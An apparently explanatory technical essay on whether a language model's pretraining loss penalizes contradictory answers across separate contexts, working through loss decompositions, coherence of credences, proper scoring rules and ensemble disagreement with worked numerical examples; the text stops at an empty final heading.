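# Whether Next-Token Prediction Loss Penalizes Contradictions Between Separate Contexts

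## What the pretraining loss measures and what counts as a contradiction

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining, by scoring how well it predicts each piece of a passage from the pieces before it. Suppose someone asks a model "Is it true that the Nile is longer than the Amazon?" and it answers yes. In a separate chat, the same person asks "Is it false that the Nile is longer than the Amazon?" and it answers yes again. One of the two answers must be wrong. Did anything in the pretraining score push the model away from giving both?

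Companies usually train chat models further after pretraining, on example conversations and human ratings of replies, and that later training may well add or remove contradictions. The question here concerns only the pretraining score, so it is mostly about base models, which have had only pretraining. Answering it requires an exact account of the score and care with the word "contradiction", which people use for at least three different things.

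### Tokens, contexts and document boundaries

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand. At each position, it uses the text so far, called the context, to give every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Two contexts are separate if the model never processes them together. The two chats about the Nile are separate because nothing typed in one reaches the model in the other.

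How developers split training documents determines which statements share a context. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes a common method in which developers join the documents into one long stream, with a delimiter between them, and cut the stream into blocks of fixed length, say 4,096 tokens. A long document then spans several blocks. So if a history book gives one date for a battle in chapter two and a different date in chapter nine, the two statements probably fall in separate contexts, even though one person wrote both.

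Short documents often share a block, and developers differ on whether the model can use one document while predicting the next. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes blocks of about 16,000 tokens, with a mask that lets each token draw only on tokens from its own document. The first token of a new document does not count towards the score. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) recounts that the developers of DeepSeek-V3 left such masks out, and that those of Llama 3 found they had "limited impact" in standard pretraining. Without a mask, two documents that disagree about the Nile could land in one block, and the model would process the first before predicting the second. This should be rary when hundreds of millions of documents are shuffled, unless developers group related documents on purpose, as Yang (2026) mentions in *Continually Self-Improving AI*. So for most purposes,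 separate documents are separate contexts.

### The loss and its two parts

The loss on a single prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is 0.69 nats for a probability of 0.5, 4.61 nats for 0.01, and zero for 1. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains that this is the length of the message needed to transmit the actual token using a code built from the model's probabilities. The next-token loss is the average over all the scored predictions in the training text, and training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to reduce it.

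An average over positions hides the thing that matters for contradictions, so it helps to regroup it by context. Take *n* scored predictions in all. Suppose context *c* comes up n_c times, and token *x* follows it in a fraction p_c(x) of those cases, while the model gives *x* the probability q_c(x). The average cost of these n_c predictions is the sum, over all tokens *x*, of p_c(x) times −log q_c(x). Since −log q equals −log p plus log(p/q), that sum splits into two parts, and the whole loss becomes

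L(q) = Σ_c w(c) · [ H(p_c) + KL(p_c ‖ q_c) ]

The symbols mean the following.

- w(c) is the context weight, n_c divided by *n*: the share of all scored predictions that context *c* makes up.
- p_c is the target distribution, meaning how often each next token really follows *c* in the training text.
- q_c is the model's own distribution over next tokens after *c*.
- H(p_c) is the entropy, the sum of −p_c(x) log p_c(x). It measures how unpredictable the text itself is after *c*, and no model can get below it.
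- KL(p_c ‖ q_c) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p_c(x) log(p_c(x)/q_c(x)). It is zero when the model's probabilities equal the text's frequencies and positive otherwise.

The excess loss is the weighted sum of the KL terms. For example, if the answer to a question in the text is "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, and the model assigns them probabilities of 70% and 30%, the entropy is 0.325 nats, the KL term is 0.116 nats, and the loss in that context is their sum, 0.441 nats per prediction.

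The loss is a sum of a great many terms, each with a very small weight. Yang pretrained models on a corpus of 582 million documents and 482 billion tokens. A question that appeared a thousand times in that corpus, with identical wording, would have a weight of about two billionths, and an excess of 0.116 nats on its answer would add about a quarter of a billionth of a nat to the loss.

Almost every long context occurs exactly once in the corpus, so if p_c is computed from the corpus alone, a single token follows that context with frequency 1. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024), which also writes the loss over distinct contexts, accordingly treats the next-token distributions as sparse. With this definition, the best possible model recites its corpus and, as Aboulalaâ points out, gives any new passage probability zero. It is more useful to define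 p_c over the whole population of text from which the corpus is sampled, which leaves the formula unchanged. A model can approximate these population frequencies by applying what it has learned from similar contexts.

The logarithmic loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. It is also local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the token that came up. Aboulalaâ notes that, up to rescaling, it is the only strictly proper rule that is local. A model therefore does best in each context by matching the text's frequencies, even if the text is wrong about rivers. If nine writers in ten make the same mistake, the optimal probability for that mistake is 0.9.

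### Three things that go by the name of contradiction

Chat systems usually draw their answers at random according to the model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 when asked whether the claim about the Nile is true, and 0.3 when asked whether it is false. These probabilities are consistent, but two separate chats, one asking each question, will both produce "yes" in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of cases. The pair of answers at the start therefore does not by itself show anything wrong with the model's probabilities. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) gives a similar example, based on a 2022 survey of American adults, in which a model answers that the Earth is round 80% of the time, that it is flat 10%, and that it is not sure 10%. One conversation in ten then contains a confident statement that the Earth is flat, and about one pair of conversations in six contains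 one "round" answer and one "flat" answer, although the underlying distribution is the same throughout. These contradictions are between *sampled answers*, and a user could eliminate them by always taking the most probable reply, without altering the model.

A model can also have *incoherent credences*. A credence is the probability a model gives to a proposition, and a set of credences is coherent if it obeys the probability axioms, which imply that the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to the Nile claim and 0.6 to its negation. Someone who takes these as fair prices will pay 0.70 for a ticket worth 1 if the Nile is longer and 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it is not. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor spends 1.30, gets back 1.00 and loses 0.30 whether or not the Nile is longer. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Andrews and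 Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the largest profit that such bets can guarantee. They asked models to forecast events constructed from stock returns and computed the profit by linear programming, which does not require knowing how the events turn out. Irrelevant details in the context could raise the measure by an order of magnitude.

That last finding points to a second way credences can fail. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a single-author preprint, requires that credences satisfy the axioms and that a proposition get the same credence in every context that merely rewords the question. A model could give 0.9 and 0.1 to a claim and its negation in formal English, but 0.6 and 0.4 in slang. Each pair sums to 1, but the model gives the same claim two different credences. Incoherent credences can also produce consistent answers.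 If a model gives 0.95 to a claim and 0.15 to its negation, the credences sum to 1.10, but its most probable replies, "yes" to the claim and "no" to the negation, agree with each other.

An apparent contradiction can also come from treating *string probabilities* as probabilities of propositions. A model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, and one event can be described in many ways. "Heads" and "the coin landed on heads" split the probability between them, so neither string's probability is the model's probability of heads. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore tests whether a model's probabilities stay the same when only the description of an event changes, as well as whether the probabilities of an event and its complement sum to 1. What writers choose to mention also affects string probabilities. Wagner and Abend cite evidence that models are biased towards describing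 bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention the colour of yellow ones.

In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) report that SmolLM2-135M, a small base model, gives "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and about 0.00003 after "A computer is an". Read as credences in a claim and its negation, these look incoherent, because they sum to less than 0.01 when they should sum to 1. The sensible explanation is that many words correctly complete the negative sentence. Richardson and colleagues estimate that about fifty would do as well as "airplane", so even a good completion gets a small probability. They rescale the raw probabilities to allow for this before testing any logical relation. Even without rescaling, "airplane" is more probable in the negative sentence, where it is correct, by a factor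 of well over a hundred.

### Reading a credence off "yes" and "no"

To test coherence at all, one needs a rule that turns token probabilities into credences. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose one that they call the Minimal Assent Connection. Put the question "Is it the case that *p*?" to the model. Add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent ("yes", "sure", "indeed" and so on), add up those that dissent, and divide:

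credence in *p* = assent / (assent + dissent)

In practice, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are often enough, though how good this approximation is has to be tested for each model. If "yes" has probability 0.36 and "no" has 0.04, the credence is 0.36/0.40 = 0.9, and the remaining 0.60, which may be on evasions or changes of subject, is ignored. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave the negation rule out of the definition, so the credence in *p* and the credence in not-*p* need not sum to 1. This makes the ratio usable here, because a measure that guaranteed coherence could never detect a contradiction.

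When a model has zero excess loss on a question, its ratio equals the share of assenting replies among all the assenting and dissenting replies to that question in the text. So for a base model the ratio measures which reply is likely to come next, and it may not measure belief. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that base models have beliefs, because beliefs must be held to a standard of truth and pretraining rewards only a match with text. They therefore argue that norms of coherence do not apply to such models. They add that the ratio captures only "revealed" belief and would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

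Wagner and Abend go further, objecting that a person who thinks a claim is 70% likely and has to choose an answer will normally choose "yes". If everyone in the training text answers like that, a perfect predictor puts all its probability on "yes", so the ratio is 1 even though the writers' credence was 0.7. They would rather have the model state a probability in words, although they concede that these probabilities are often poorly calibrated too. This is a good objection to using the ratio to forecast events. It matters less for a question about pretraining, because the loss acts on the probabilities of "yes" and "no", whatever they represent.

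The two chats about the Nile now have three possible outcomes. If we ignore replies other than "yes" and "no", a model whose ratio is 0.9 for both questions differs from a coherent model with ratios of 0.9 and 0.1 only on "Is it false that the Nile is longer than the Amazon?"

- **The contradiction raises the loss.** The training text answers that question "yes" one time in ten. The contradictory model then pays an excess of 1.76 nats each time the question comes up, and the coherent one pays nothing.
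- **The contradiction leaves the loss unchanged.** The question never occurs in the training text, so its context weight is zero and the loss is the same for both models.
- **The contradiction lowers the loss.** The text answers "yes" nine times in ten to *both* questions, perhaps because people who write "Is it false that...?" are mostly about to confirm that it is. Now the coherent model pays the 1.76 nats, and further training on the same text would move it towards contradicting itself.

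## Why the loss contains no term that compares two contexts

In all three outcomes for the Nile, the loss on one question did not depend on the model's answer to the other. The same is true of any pair of separate contexts.

1. The next-token loss is a weighted sum with one term for each context.
2. Each term contains the model's probabilities in that one context and nothing about its probabilities in any other.
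3. So two models with the same excess loss in every context have the same total loss, whether or not their answers fit together.

The next-token loss is separable, meaning that changing the answer in one context changes the loss by the same amount whatever the answers in other contexts are. A loss that penalised contradictions directly would need a term that depends on the answers in two contexts, such as the square of q("yes" | "Is A true?") + q("yes" | "Is A false?") − 1, which is zero when the two credences sum to 1. The next-token loss has no such term, and replacing the logarithm with another score for single answers, such as squared error, would not add one.

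### A tie between a coherent and an incoherent model

Suppose writers split evenly on a claim A, so that in the training text half the replies to "Is A true?" are "yes", and so are half the replies to "Is A false?". Suppose also that the only replies are "yes" and "no", and that the two questions come up equally often.

| | "Yes" to "Is A true?" | "Yes" to "Is A false?" | Sum | Excess loss over both answers |
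|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.0408 |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.0408 |

Every answer by either model is wrong by 0.1, which adds 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204 nats to the loss. The total is the same for both models, even though Model 1's errors are in opposite directions, which keeps it coherent, and Model 2's are in the same direction.

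The tie does not depend on an even split. Suppose the text answers "yes" 70% of the time to "Is A true?" and 30% of the time to "Is A false?". A coherent model that assigns "yes" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an excess loss of 0.028 nats on each question. A model that assigns 0.8 and about 0.415 has the same excess loss, but its credences sum to about 1.215. For almost any error in one direction, some error in the other direction gives the same loss, and only one of the two keeps the credences coherent.

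A well-known theorem seems to rule this out. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves that, under a proper scoring rule, for every incoherent forecast there is a coherent one that scores better however the facts turn out. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, credits the result to Predd and colleagues and gives its conditions: a finite set of possible outcomes and a rule that is strictly proper, additive and continuous. The log score is such a rule, so another forecast should score better than Model 2's whether or not A is true. If A is true, the right answers are "yes" and "no", and Model 2's loss is −ln 0.6 − ln 0.4 = 1.427 nats. If A is false, its loss is again 1.427. A forecast of 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 1.386 in both cases.

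But the theorem guarantees only that some coherent forecast beats Model 2, and Model 1 is not that forecast. Model 1's loss is 1.022 nats if A is true and 1.833 if A is false, which averages 1.427 over text whose writers split evenly. The theorem also assumes that a single fact settles both answers. In pretraining, each answer depends on what some writer happened to put in some document, and the two frequencies need not sum to 1. When they do, the targets for the two answers are coherent, and a model that moves towards both becomes coherent as a by-product. Moving to 0.5 and 0.5 would lower Model 2's loss by 0.0408 nats because it would correct two separate errors, and it would lower Model 1's loss by exactly as much.

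### Two answers in one document

If both questions appear in the same document, the loss on the second answer does depend on the first answer. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. The sum of the token losses is therefore the negative log of the probability the model assigns to the document. Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022), in *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference, Active Learning, and Active Sampling*, apply the same identity to a series of labelled examples, where the loss on each label is conditional on the earlier examples.

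Suppose half of the documents about A read "Is A true? Yes. Is A false? No." and the other half read "Is A true? No. Is A false? Yes." A model that ignores its context and assigns 0.5 to every answer has a loss of 0.693 nats on each, or 1.386 per document. A model that uses the first answer to assign 0.99 to the opposite reply has a loss of 0.693 + 0.010 = 0.703 nats. A model that tends to repeat itself, assigning 0.9 to "yes" after an earlier "yes", has a loss of 2.303 nats on the second answer alone in half of the documents. In this example, consistency within a document lowers the loss by about 0.68 nats compared with ignoring the context.

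If we cut each document in two so that each question appears alone, the lowest achievable loss on the two answers rises to 1.386 nats. No model can lower this by being consistent, because the earlier answer is no longer in the context when it predicts the later one.

### Joint and marginal prediction

Researchers studying uncertainty in neural networks draw the same distinction between *marginal* and *joint* prediction. A marginal prediction gives probabilities for one outcome, while a joint prediction gives probabilities for every combination of several outcomes. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) illustrate the difference in *The Neural Testbed* with two coins. One is known to be fair. The other is a trick coin that either always lands heads or always lands tails, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The right prediction for a single toss of either coin is 50% heads. For two tosses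 of the fair coin, each of the four combinations has a 25% probability. For two tosses of the trick coin, two heads and two tails each have a 50% probability, and a mixed result is impossible.

If the trick coin is forecast with the fair coin's probabilities, the expected loss on each toss scored separately is 0.693 nats, the lowest possible for a single toss. When a pair of tosses is scored together, the expected loss is 1.386 nats, compared with 0.693 for the correct table. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) defines a family of scores that reflect such differences. The cross-entropy of order τ is the expected negative log of the probability that the forecaster gave to τ outcomes together, and at order 1 it is the ordinary loss. In the paper's example, one agent believes that a coin lands heads two times in three, and another believes that it always lands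 heads, with probability 2/3, or always tails, with probability 1/3. The agents tie at order 1, but the first gives five tails in a row a probability of 1/243 and the second gives it 1/3.

Trained networks can also make similarly accurate marginal predictions but differ in the quality of their joint predictions. Osband, Wen and colleagues trained seven kinds of classifier on small synthetic problems. Accuracy ranged only from 0.790 to 0.796, and the error in marginal predictions, measured by KL divergence, ranged from 0.122 to 0.130. On joint predictions of ten labels, the error ranged from 0.947 for the best method to 1.375 for the worst. The quality of joint predictions correlated with performance on a later decision task, but the quality of marginal predictions did not correlate significantly.

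For a language model, the next-token loss is a joint score within a context and a marginal score across separate contexts. A joint score across contexts could break the tie between Model 1 and Model 2. Ask a forecaster for one table of probabilities over the *pair* of answers, and let the true pairs always be "yes, no" or "no, yes", equally often. In any such table, the two probabilities of "yes" sum to

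1 + P(yes, yes) − P(no, no)

so credences that sum to 1.2 put at least 0.2 on "yes, yes". With Model 1's credences, the best possible table costs 0.714 nats per pair. With Model 2's, it costs 0.916.

The coin analogy is limited, however, because the rival forecasters are all coherent. They differ over whether outcomes are correlated, which is separate from whether their probabilities for a claim and its negation obey the axioms. The coins show that a marginal score does not measure relations between outcomes, and extending this point to incoherence requires the table above.

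A language model also has no such table for separate contexts. Once training has fixed its weights, its answers in two separate chats are independent draws, so the probability of a pair is the product of the two marginal probabilities. Minus the log of a product is a sum of minus logs, so the "joint" score equals the ordinary loss, which is 1.427 nats for both Model 1 and Model 2. Kirsch and colleagues make the general point that an ordinary network with one fixed set of weights gives only marginal predictions, whereas a Bayesian neural network averages over many possible settings of the weights, which makes its answers depend on one another. A language model gives a real joint prediction only when it processes both questions in one context.

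Putting random questions together would not help much either. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen et al., 2022) describes a bag of *M* coins, each with its own unknown bias, and an agent that treats every toss as an independent 50–50 event. When the test consists of τ tosses of randomly drawn coins, the agent's score is within a term of order τ³/M of the best possible, because the same coin rarely comes up twice. In a simple classification problem with five or more input dimensions, even 10,000 random inputs were not enough to give a twofold gap between the ideal agent and an uninformed one. Ten inputs were enough when the researchers drew them all from just two points, so that inputs repeated. By the same reasoning, unrelated documents that share a training block with no mask between them will rarely test whether a model's answers agree.

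### One distribution over strings

A left-to-right model is always consistent in the sense that its next-token probabilities, multiplied along a text, define a single probability distribution over strings. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) shows this by counting. Specifying a distribution over texts of length *L* with a vocabulary of |V| tokens takes |V|^L − 1 free numbers, and a left-to-right model supplies exactly that many. For texts of length two with a vocabulary of two tokens, the model supplies three numbers, one for the first token and one for the second token after each possible first token. Any choice of these probabilities gives a valid distribution, so even an untrained model is consistent in this sense.

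Such a model need not have coherent credences. In a distribution over strings, "yes" after "Is A true?" and "yes" after "Is A false?" are events about different texts, not complementary events, so the probability axioms place no joint constraint on them. Model 2 is a valid distribution over strings if half of all texts begin "Is A true?", half begin "Is A false?", and 60% of each kind continue with "yes". The probabilities of all texts still sum to 1. The answers contradict each other only when read as claims about A.

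Experiments confirm that consistency over strings does not carry over to answers. In *CONTESTS*, Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024) hid two neighbouring words in a text and asked models to fill the blanks. They computed the probability of the original pair in two ways, starting with either word and then conditioning the other on it. The results should be equal. For the eleven models that generate text left to right, versions of Llama 2 and Flan-T5, the researchers wrote the blanks into a prompt, so each order used different prompts and therefore separate contexts. All eleven showed a statistically significant lean towards one order on Wikipedia text, and nine did on news articles that appeared after their training data ended. The test looks for a systematic lean, so a model with large but balanced errors would pass it. Part of the discrepancy could also come from models misunderstanding the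 task.

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) gives an example closer to ordinary questions. It compares two answers that the same model gave to the same question under different prompts, using confidence scores computed from the answers' tokens. In a bare context, the two scores differed by only 0.008. Under the prompt that had produced one of the answers, that answer scored 0.187 higher than the other. So how strongly the model preferred one answer depended on the context, even though the models' distributions over strings were valid throughout.

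### Masked models can conflict even over strings

Masked language models, which learn to recover hidden tokens from the text on both sides, lack the chain rule's guarantee. Such a model can predict any word from any selection of the others, so it gives many more probabilities than a single distribution needs. Even with a vocabulary of two tokens and texts of length two, predicting each position from the other takes four free numbers, while three are enough to fix a distribution. Suppose a model fills two blanks by giving "New" 0.5 and then "York" 0.8, but in the reverse order gives "York" 0.3 and then "New" 0.9. The probability of "New York" is then 0.40 in the first order and 0.27 in the second, and no distribution over strings yields both.

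Training scores each of these predictions separately, so the argument about separate contexts also applies here, on a smaller scale. *Path-Dependent Denoising* (Kim, 2026), a purely theoretical paper, makes the same point about diffusion language models, a recent kind of masked model that fills in a text over several steps. Developers train these models on local predictions, and typically nothing in the architecture makes those predictions compatible. Kim proves that the conflict disappears in the limit where every prediction matches the data exactly, because all the predictions then come from the one distribution that produced the text.

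Real models fall well short of that limit. Young and colleagues gave UL2-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model from 2022, the same multiple-choice questions while varying which tokens they hid. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, two such versions led to different answers 14% of the time on average. The problem persists in newer systems. Yao (2026), in *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models*, took 1,000 web texts and had the diffusion model LLaDA-2.1-mini score a fixed continuation of 128 tokens, changing only the order in which the tokens were revealed within blocks of 32. The average log-probability was −3.00 nats per token from left to right and −3.49 in the worst order, a difference of about 63 nats over the 128 tokens. This gap shows how far the predictions can conflict, but ordinary use may not produce one as large, because the worst order was deliberately hard and requires knowing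 the text in advance.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a related experiment with left-to-right training in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*. They trained 27 small GPT-2 models on neuroscience papers, with the tokens in normal order, reverse order or a fixed scrambled order. They prove that a single true distribution gives a text the same probability in any order. The forward and backward models' results were close, with a correlation above 0.99 across texts, but the forward models consistently did better, and the scrambled ones did much worse. Each model is consistent with itself, but models that learned the same text from different sequences of predictions disagreed, and matching the text only approximately did not remove the disagreement.

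Masked prediction is an imperfect parallel to asking yes-or-no questions about A and not-A. Perfect training would make a masked model's predictions consistent with each other because they all describe the same strings, but it would make credences in A and not-A consistent only if writers' answers to the two questions were consistent.

### The weights link the answers

The loss is separable as a function of the model's answers but not as a function of its weights, because each weight affects many answers. A training step that changes the answer to "Is A true?" will therefore usually change the answer to "Is A false?" too. This link between answers is compatible with the argument, because no term in the loss rewards or penalizes the form the link takes.

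Two toy models illustrate this. Each has a single adjustable weight, which sets the probability of "yes" after "Is A true?". The first model ignores the word "false" and gives "yes" the same probability after "Is A false?". The second is built to give one minus that probability. Both are trained on text that contains only "Is A true?", answered "yes" 90% of the time. Both reach 0.9 on that question and have zero excess loss. On "Is A false?", the first model now gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. Because each model uses the same weight for both questions, training on the first question also changed the answer to the second, and the first model's answers contradict each other.

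Real networks have billions of weights and may well learn to handle negation because it helps with many other predictions, but whether they do depends on the network and the text. Sharing weights does not guarantee consistent predictions, since UL2-20B and LLaDA-2.1-mini each compute all their predictions with a single set of weights and those predictions still conflict.

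## When contradictory answers raise the loss

The next-token loss compares each of a model's answers with the text, not with its other answers, but contradictory answers can still raise it. If writers answer a question in the same proportions in two contexts, both contexts have the same target distribution. Two different answer distributions cannot both match it, so at least one must have excess loss. In this case, the increase in loss has an exact formula.

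### The cost of disagreement

The simplest case is one question asked in two wordings. A question and its negation also work if we count "no" to "Is A false?" as the same answer as "yes" to "Is A true?", which renames the answers without changing the loss. The two contexts then share a target distribution if writers answer "yes" to "Is A true?" as often as they answer "no" to "Is A false?", for example 70% of the time.

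Suppose several contexts share the target p. Context *i* has weight w_i, the model's answer there is the distribution q_i, and the weights add up to W. For each possible reply *x*, take the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to *x*, weighting context *i* by its share w_i/W. Let Z be the sum of these geometric means over all replies. Dividing each of them by Z gives a proper distribution, the pooled answer q̄. The excess loss over these contexts is then

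Σ_i w_i · KL(p ‖ q_i) = W · KL(p ‖ q̄) − W · ln Z

The derivation takes three steps.

1. The log of a weighted geometric mean is the weighted average of the logs. So the weighted average of −ln q_i(x) is −ln(Z · q̄(x)), which equals −ln q̄(x) − ln Z.
2. Averaging over replies in the proportions p(x) gives the loss per unit of weight. The term −ln Z is the same for every reply, so averaging leaves it unchanged.
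3. Subtracting the entropy of p from both sides turns the losses into KL terms, and multiplying by W gives the formula.

The term W · KL(p ‖ q̄) is the pooled error, which measures how far the pooled answer is from the text. The term −W ln Z is the disagreement penalty. A geometric mean is never greater than the ordinary average of the same numbers, and the two are equal only if the numbers are identical. The ordinary averages of the probabilities sum to 1, so Z, the sum of the geometric means, is at most 1 and the disagreement penalty is never negative. It is zero only if the model gives the same probabilities in every context with nonzero weight.

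Suppose the target for A is 0.7 and each question has a weight of 1. The model answers "yes" to "Is A true?" with probability 0.8 and "no" to "Is A false?" with probability 0.6, so its credence in A is 0.8 in the first context and 0.6 in the second. The geometric means are √(0.8 × 0.6) = 0.6928 and √(0.2 × 0.4) = 0.2828, so Z is 0.9757 and the pooled credence is 0.710. The disagreement adds −2 ln 0.9757 = 0.0493 nats to the loss. The pooled error adds only 0.0005 nats, because 0.710 is close to the target. The table compares this model with some others.

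| Credence in A from "Is A true?" | Credence in A from "Is A false?" | Cost of disagreement | Pooled error | Total excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.0019 | 0.0000 | 0.0019 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.0493 | 0.0005 | 0.0498 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.0432 | 0.0432 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.0563 | 0.0563 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2231 | 0.0128 | 0.2359 |

The model with credences of 0.8 and 0.6 contradicts itself, and nearly all of its excess loss comes from this disagreement. Copying 0.6 into the other context would make it consistent and lower its loss, but copying 0.8 would raise its loss. The contradictory model's loss is exactly halfway between the losses of the two consistent models that would result.

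The loss is still separable even though the disagreement term depends on both answers, because the formula only divides up an existing total. If the model's second credence moves from 0.6 to 0.8, the disagreement term falls by 0.0493 nats and the pooled error rises by 0.0558. The net rise of 0.0066 nats would be the same whatever the first answer was. This also explains why Model 1 and Model 2 tied. Both had an excess loss of 0.0408 nats, but Model 1's was all pooled error and Model 2's was all disagreement.

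Large contradictions raise the loss much more. In the Nile example, the contradictory model's excess loss is 1.76 nats, of which 1.02 comes from disagreement and 0.74 from the error of its pooled credence of 0.5.

### The same formula for groups of networks

Researchers worked out this kind of arithmetic in the 1990s for ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks whose outputs are combined. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1995), showed that the squared error of an averaged prediction equals the average squared error of the members minus their "ambiguity", the weighted variance of their outputs around the average. Heskes, in *Selecting weighting factors in logarithmic opinion pools* (1998), proved the corresponding result for probabilities scored by KL divergence. The single distribution with the smallest weighted average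 divergence to the members' distributions is their rescaled geometric mean, and that smallest average is −ln Z. The loss added by disagreement therefore measures how far the members' distributions are from a single shared distribution.

For a question with two possible replies, Heskes shows that pooling amounts to averaging log-odds. Credences of 0.8 and 0.6 have log-odds of ln 4 = 1.386 and ln 1.5 = 0.405, which average to 0.896, a credence of 0.710. The loss added by disagreement grows roughly with the square of the gap between the log-odds, so small contradictions add very little loss. In the table, narrowing the gap between credences from 0.2 to 0.04, a fifth as wide, cuts the added loss to about a twenty-fifth. If one member gives a reply zero probability, the pool does too, whatever the others predict. A model that was certain of "yes" in one context and certain of "no" in the other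 would have a Z of zero and an infinite added loss.

Krogh and Vedelsby wanted the networks in their ensemble to disagree because the formula shows that, at a given average error, more disagreement makes the combined answer more accurate. But pretraining doesn't combine a language model's answers from separate contexts, so the loss reflects the average error of the individual answers, not the lower error of a combined answer.

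Krogh and Vedelsby also observe that anyone can measure ambiguity without knowing the correct answers, because it depends only on the networks' outputs, and that it gives a lower bound on the average error. They trained five small networks to approximate a square wave and found that the error tended to be large where the networks disagreed. When they added training examples one at a time, choosing the most ambiguous of 800 random candidates each time, the networks predicted significantly better than with randomly chosen examples. Similarly, someone with no access to a language model's training text can compute −ln Z from its answers to two questions. If the text answers both in the same proportions, the excess loss per unit of weight is at least −ln Z. Low ambiguity doesn't imply low error, as Krogh and Vedelsby point out, because networks can agree on a wrong answer. The model that answers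 0.8 twice is an example.

The split also depends on the choice of loss. *Bias-variance decompositions* (Heskes, 2025) discusses the related problem of dividing a network's expected loss into a systematic error and a variance between training runs. Squared error divides easily. With zero-one loss, which counts only wrong answers, either the parts do not add up to the expected loss or their definitions lack the properties that make them meaningful. Zero-one loss is also unaffected by the contradiction in the example, because the same reply is the most probable one at credences of both 0.8 and 0.6.

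### Why some coherent forecast is always better

The formula covers contexts that share one target. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* gives a theorem that covers any logical relation between the questions. For every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better however the facts turn out. Conversely, no other forecast scores at least as well as a coherent one in every case.

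The theorem is easy to check with the log score for a claim A and its negation. Replacing the credences of 0.8 and 0.6 with the pooled credence of 0.710 in both contexts lowers the loss from 0.734 to 0.685 nats if A is true, and from 2.526 to 2.476 nats if A is false. The reduction, which is the extra loss due to disagreement, is 0.0493 nats in both cases because −ln Z is the same for every reply.

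The general proof is geometric. A forecast about *n* claims is a point with *n* coordinates, and so is each possible outcome, a combination of true (1) and false (0) values. The coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of these outcomes. For A and its negation, they form the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Every proper scoring rule defines a kind of distance, and the coherent forecast closest to an incoherent one is closer to every outcome than the incoherent forecast is. For the log score, the coherent forecast closest to (0.8, 0.4) is (0.710, 0.290), the pooled answer.

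The same method handles a claim that implies another. Predd and colleagues use a claim E that can be true only if F is true. For example, E could be "it rained in Cairo on Tuesday" and F "it rained in Cairo that week". A forecast of 0.95 for E and 0.55 for F is incoherent, since E cannot be more probable than F. Under squared error, a forecast of 0.6 for E and 0.9 for F has a lower penalty in all three possible cases, for example 0.17 against 0.205 if both claims are true. Under the log score, the closest coherent forecast gives both claims 0.828. This lowers the penalty by 0.272 nats if it rained on Tuesday or stayed dry all week, and by 1.64 nats if it rained only on some other day.

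The log score meets the theorem's conditions even though its penalty is infinite when a forecaster gives zero probability to something that happens, because the theorem's definition of continuity allows infinite penalties.

Later proofs weakened the conditions. According to Pruss, Pettigrew announced a version in which the total penalty need not be a sum over separate claims, but the proof had flaws, and Nielsen and Pruss then found correct proofs. Pruss also replaced continuity with a weaker condition that he proves is the weakest possible. When there are two possible outcomes, this condition can be pictured by plotting each coherent forecast as a point, with one axis for its accuracy under each outcome. If a rule jumps at some forecast, the upper right edge of the plot can have a gap, and one can then assign an incoherent forecast a score in the gap that no coherent forecast beats under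 both outcomes. If the edge has no gap, the theorem holds for any rule whose scores are all finite.

Assuming finitely many claims is enough for pretraining, since any corpus contains a finite number of scored predictions, even though a language model can answer endlessly many questions. *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) gives conditions under which the scoring argument still applies to infinitely many forecasts at once. Its results cover a large class of scoring rules, but not the log score. The betting argument can fail in cases where the scoring argument still holds. Suppose there are infinitely many possible states and the credences in them add up to 0.9. No finite set of bets priced at these credences guarantees a loss, but someone who takes a bet on every state can lose 0.1 for certain.

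### Degrees of incoherence

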